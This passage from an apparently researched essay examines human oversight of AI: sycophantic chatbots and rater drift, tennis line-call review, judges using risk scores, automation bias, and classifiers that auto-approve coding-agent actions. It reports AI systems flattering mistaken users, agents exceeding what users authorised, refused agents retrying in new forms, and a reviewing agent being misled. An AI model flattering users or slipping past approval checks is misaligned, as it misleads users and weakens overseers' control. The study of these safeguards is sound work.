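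Cheng and colleagues measured opinions straight after one conversation about one dispute. The three-week experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether standards change. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI system, or with none.

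By the end, people who used the flattering system were less satisfied with their conversations with other people than those who used the neutral one, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They spent about as much time with others as before, so Ibrahim and colleagues think that easy understanding from the AI led them to expect more from friends and family. That would be a small change in their standards for other people's company, not for the quality of AI answers.

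The flattering system had no detectable effect on intellectual humility (people's readiness to admit they might be wrong) or on how people rated themselves against the average person. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), however, reviews earlier, shorter experiments in which people who talked with agreeable models became more certain and more extreme in their views and thought more highly of themselves. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more. The effect on people's judgment evidently depends on the topic and the question asked.

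Apparently none of these studies tested whether flattery makes people worse at overseeing AI. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning raters to a flattering or a neutral chatbot for a few weeks, then having them all check an unfamiliar system's answers, some with known errors. If raters normally approve 30 per cent of the wrong answers, detecting a rise to 35 per cent would take about 1,400 verdicts on wrong answers in each group, and more if each rater gives many verdicts.

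Even a small change could matter if developers used the raters' verdicts in the next round of training. In the earlier example, suppose raters begin by preferring agreement in 55 per cent of comparisons, and months of flattery raise this to 60 per cent. The gap in scores between agreement and correction would double, from 0.20 to 0.41. With heavy training, the next chatbot would agree with the user's mistake 76 per cent of the time instead of 54. Nobody has shown that raters' standards shift like this. A developer could check for a shift by giving its raters the same set of old answers every few months.

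### When predicting approval is part of being helpful

A helpful assistant has to predict what people want, for example that someone who asks for a short summary will be annoyed by a long one. People's preferences also contain a lot of information about quality. On 60 to 70 per cent of Shapira and colleagues' questions, the reward models gave higher scores to correcting the user. In Chandna and colleagues' repaired experiment, a reward model built from ordinary users' preferences made the answers much more accurate. When the assistant can find the right answer and the rater can recognise it, giving that answer is often the easiest way to win approval.

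Some people also want to hear that they are right, and it isn't obvious that a developer should overrule them. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging systems, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one. Those people tended to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging system more often said that it gave the most objective advice. Letting people choose would respect both groups, provided they know which kind of system they are choosing.

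Objective systems do seem to get less approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated their satisfaction with an objective assistant at 3.76 on average, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version, and trusted it less. On average, they were also more satisfied with the ordinary version than with the flattering ones, and trusted it more. So users may dislike coldness more than they enjoy flattery, and a developer might be able to make corrections more welcome without making them less accurate.

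The argument from helpfulness works best when the goal is to satisfy the user, and less well when the user's approval is supposed to be evidence of something else. A person who asks for a poem can decide whether they like it, and no later discovery will prove them wrong. An engineer who approves a program is vouching that it works, but their approval isn't good evidence of that if the system won it with a program that only looks right. The same user can be in both positions in one conversation if they ask for a friendly tone and then ask whether a contract is safe to sign.

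Asking for approval later can bring it closer to merit. *RLHS* (2025) had evaluators rate advice after seeing a simulation of what would happen if someone followed it. In simulated tests and experiments with people, this training left users better off than training on immediate ratings, and they remained highly satisfied. The system still learned to predict approval, but from people who had seen simulated consequences. The method depends on the simulation's accuracy, which may be poor when the results of a decision take years to appear.

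Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a mistaken user, and they calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. Developers would need software that reliably detects such agreement, and a chatbot trained with the penalty might learn to agree in ways the software misses. Developers can also keep some overseers' verdicts out of training and use them only to check the result, much as a court could seal some forecasts. Those overseers would need enough time and knowledge to find the errors, and enough authority to stop a release that users like.

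## Whether human reviewers decide better when AI predicts or audits them

AI can also help the people who oversee it, by showing them a prediction before they decide or auditing their verdicts afterwards. The best field evidence on auditing comes from professional tennis, where officials have worked under an automatic check since 2006.

### Tennis officials under electronic review

In March 2006 the men's professional tennis tour began letting players challenge line calls. A camera system called Hawk-Eye reconstructs where the ball landed, with an average error of 3.6 millimetres, and a screen shows the result to the whole stadium. If Hawk-Eye's reading contradicts the official's call, it replaces the call. Officials decide without seeing the reading, but they know a player may challenge them.

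*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares 109 matches played without these challenges with 589 played with them. At some tournaments, cameras recorded where balls landed even before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could find officials' mistakes in both periods, including those that no player challenged. The studies of American and Croatian judges relied on appeals, so they could not find mistakes that no one appealed. The table shows how officials' calls, before any correction, changed once players could challenge them.

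| Where the ball landed | Mistake | Change under review |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 mm outside the line | Calling it in | 8.6 points more often |
| Up to 20 mm inside the line | Calling it out | 4.1 points less often |
| Within 100 mm of the line | Either | 1.1 points less often, not statistically significant |
| Within 20 mm of the line, serves only | Either | 7.3 points more often |

When a machine would catch their mistakes, officials mainly changed the kind of mistake they made, calling the ball in more often when in doubt. They also got worse at judging the closest serves, but there is no sign of a general decline from carelessness, which is a common worry.

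The likely reason is that a wrong "out" call is more awkward to put right. Reversing a wrong "in" call normally just gives the point to the challenger. A wrong "out" call has already stopped the rally, so the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too. Challenges corrected 34 per cent of wrong "in" calls near the line and 22 per cent of wrong "out" calls. Officials therefore moved towards the mistake that was corrected more often, which a wish to avoid correction would not explain by itself.

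Tournaments did not adopt challenges at random, and nearly all the matches without them were played earlier. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments they had observed both with and without challenges, the shift was about 30 per cent smaller and could have been due to chance. But calls within a match support their interpretation. After a public reversal, officials' next close calls moved away from the mistake they had just made, and moved further after a wrong "out" call.

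In the raw figures, officials got 13.9 of every 100 close calls wrong before players could challenge them, and 12.5 once they could. Corrections then reduced the 12.5 to 9.0. About 70 per cent of the improvement therefore came from Hawk-Eye correcting calls, and the rest from officials making fewer mistakes.

A developer who audits reviewers of AI might see a similar shift. Approving an agent's request lets the work continue, as an "in" call does, while refusing stops it. If a wrong refusal annoys a user and a wrong approval usually goes unnoticed, reviewers may start to approve doubtful requests, even if they make the same number of mistakes overall. Almog and colleagues calculate that if a wrong "in" call is more than about four times as bad as a wrong "out" call, the change in officials' behaviour makes review less valuable, leaving aside the effort of correcting mistakes. Wrongly letting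 an agent delete a database could easily be far more than four times as bad as wrongly refusing a harmless command, so an audit should count the two kinds of mistake separately.

### Judges who see a risk score

The risk scores that courts use for defendants offer evidence of when judges defer to a machine and when they overrule it.

Judges seem to respond to risk scores without making clearly better decisions. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences after a court system introduced the scores, but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, perhaps because their aims differed from those the software was designed for. The study detected no gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. An earlier draft reported that defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got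 shorter ones, but that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) reports a randomised experiment with a pretrial risk score. Seeing the score's recommendation did not make a judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which analysed preliminary data from the same experiment, also found little overall effect, but some signs that the judge became more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores. Such changes partly cancel out, so an average effect close to zero can hide them.

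An explicit recommendation can affect judges even when it tells them nothing new about the defendant. Kentucky judges already saw risk scores, and in June 2011 they also began to receive recommendations in cases with scores below a cut-off (Plausibly Exogenous, *Algorithmic Help*, 2023). Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because they could point out that the software had advised leniency if a defendant they released went on to commit a violent crime.

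*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. That is compatible with Albright's result, which concerns only marginal cases. Reviewers of AI may also want protection from blame. A contractor who wrongly approves a program that another system labelled safe can blame the label, but one who wrongly rejects it has no such excuse.

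### People who check AI output

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

Wrong suggestions from AI can mislead even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 and 20 per cent correctly. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, so the experiment probably shows the bias at its strongest.

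The harm a wrong prediction does depends partly on what the reviewer sees. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), paid raters used a second AI model to help them check facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini. The table covers 280 sentences for which the second model's confidence was low. That model's own verdicts were right for about 60 per cent of them.

| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the helper was right | Raters' accuracy when the helper was wrong |
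|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and the helper's verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

Evidence alone helped raters when the helper was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the helper's reasoning and verdict led to more correct ratings when the helper was right but more mistakes when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not clearly improve.

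These results changed as the raters gained experience. By a later round, their unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75 to 83 per cent. Evidence no longer helped them, and a version that included the helper's verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A developer would therefore have to keep testing whether its reviewers still benefit from help.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested help from GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, on a wider range of questions. On the questions where the model was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent. The model alone got 37.7 per cent right. Most of the improvement came from people adopting the model's correct answers, which adds little to their value as a check on it. Where the model was wrong,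 people's accuracy rose by only five percentage points, which could be chance.

Rejecting more of an AI system's advice helps only if people reject the bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode an AI system in 30.5 per cent of trials, but the system was right in about two-thirds of those. Changing how the system presented its advice affected how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

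Reviewers may also not notice that they have checked too little. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people oversee a coding agent that sometimes wrote programs with a hidden defect. The programs passed the automatic checks, which participants knew were basic. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79 per cent of the cases where they missed it, they were highly confident that the program met every requirement. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Better displays may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new way of presenting an agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but hardly changed their accuracy.

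A visible failure made participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study more careful, but apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects straight after a program that failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Halfway through the session they learned how their first three programs had really performed, and their success rate on hidden defects then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. This feedback is the closest any of these experiments comes to the tennis audit, but everyone received it, so the improvement may be due to practice.

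Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether extra work discourages corrections. They asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. Some had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. This group made fewer corrections and accepted more errors than the others, but also changed fewer correct figures. As in tennis, the main effect was on the kind of mistake people made, and the group's overall accuracy was no lower.

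A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, but people who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors. Participants caught 82 per cent of misspelt or invented figures but only 31 per cent of errors that they had to understand the reporting rules to spot. As AI systems make fewer careless mistakes, the second kind will probably make up a larger share of the errors reviewers see.

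### Whether it helps to decide first

A reviewer of AI could record a verdict before seeing the AI's, like a judge who notes a provisional sentence first. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance on AI.

Recent evidence is more indirect. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which people gave an answer and an AI system then gave a different one. The odds of switching to the AI's answer were 42 per cent lower for each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale. For example, if someone had an even chance of switching, a person one point more confident would switch about 37 per cent of the time. The study had only 27 participants, and all of them answered before the AI did, so it cannot show whether answering first made them more independent. Keeping a confident answer helps only if confident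 answers are more likely to be right, which was not the case for the people overseeing the coding agent.

Recording a reviewer's first verdict is useful even if doing so doesn't change the final one. Suppose a reviewer's final verdicts match the AI's in 95 of 100 cases. If the first verdicts matched in 93, the reviewer mostly reached the same conclusion independently. If they matched in only 70, the reviewer switched to the AI's verdict in at least 25 cases, and the developer can check how many of those switches were mistakes.

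None of these experiments showed reviewers a forecast of their own verdict. Reviewers would have less reason to follow such a forecast than an AI system's view of the right answer, but a busy reviewer might treat the forecast as a recommendation anyway.

### Approval on the reviewer's behalf

If reviewers approve almost everything, a developer may predict their approval instead of asking for it. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, was designed to ask users before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests.

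Suppose a developer trains a classifier, software that sorts requests into categories, to predict which requests users will approve and which they will refuse. Out of every 100 requests, users approve 93 and refuse 7. A rule that always predicts approval is 93 per cent accurate but identifies none of the refusals. A classifier that identified all seven refusals but wrongly predicted eight others would be 92 per cent accurate, so a developer who chose by accuracy would pick the rule that always predicts approval.

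A classifier that predicted users' decisions perfectly could still be a poor safeguard, because users approve dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent and were at one point shown a clearly dangerous command in place of the one they would have seen. Only 13.6 per cent refused it, so a classifier that predicted these testers perfectly would have approved it about 86 per cent of the time. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

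Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. It is a language model that follows written rules about which actions to block and judges whether the user has authorised each action. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decisions. In earlier tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

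In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some code has not authorised it to overwrite the project's history.

The experiment with testers may make human review look worse than it is, because they worked in a test environment where a bad command could not harm their own projects. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, which is more attractive if it can work for hours without interruption. The company made automatic approval the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

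OpenAI has a similar system for its coding agent, Codex, which normally works in a restricted area of the user's computer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second AI agent that reviews requests to act outside that area. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review. The second agent approved 713 and refused seven, and the user had to step in for three. The second agent refused 90.3 per cent of artificial test cases in which the coding agent overstepped its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the second agent and that it isn't a defence against a model that hides its intentions.

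Automatic approval might improve human oversight if it saves people's attention for the decisions that need it. Claude Code's users approved 97 per cent of requests to run individual actions by August 2026, but rejected 39 per cent of the plans it showed them. Some of those rejections were probably matters of taste, but people still seem to think harder about a plan than about their fiftieth command of the day. The danger is that a developer will train its next classifier on approvals that people gave out of habit, and so teach it to approve too readily.

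### How reviewers of AI differ from judges

Judges usually have to give reasons, but a person who approves a command often just clicks a button, which leaves no evidence that they read the command. A developer that wanted reasons would have to ask for them after some approvals as well as after refusals, because Beck and colleagues' results suggest that requiring extra work only for refusals would discourage people from refusing.

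Nobody appeals against most wrong approvals either, because the agent got what it asked for and the people it harms may never find out who approved the action. An agent that is refused can try again in another form, somewhat like a plaintiff looking for a friendlier court. Anthropic's system limits this by returning to manual approval after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

Few reviewers of AI have job security close to a federal judge's. Jain and colleagues' raters and Beck and colleagues' participants were online workers hired for short tasks, and Beck and colleagues paid theirs £1.95 to check ten tables. A developer can stop hiring reviewers whose verdicts it dislikes, and may want approvals for commercial reasons. These reviewers are in a weaker position than American immigration judges, whose employer also cares about the results. A developer with a forecast for each reviewer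 could choose lenient ones before a product release without dismissing anyone. Random assignment would prevent this only if the developer did not also choose the pool. Users who oversee an agent on their own computers are more independent, since the developer cannot dismiss them and they suffer some of the consequences of a mistake.

Reviewers of AI are in one respect easier to hold to account than judges, because a developer can plant known errors in their queue, as Anthropic did with its testers. A court could hardly slip a fake asylum claim into a judge's caseload. A developer can also give the same item to several reviewers. Planted errors let developers check whether a reviewer is right, as Hawk-Eye does for line calls. Warning reviewers whenever they depart from the predicted verdict, as Chinese courts warn judges about their drafts, would show only whether they agree with the prediction.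 But developers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, and a reviewer who catches all of those may still miss a new kind.
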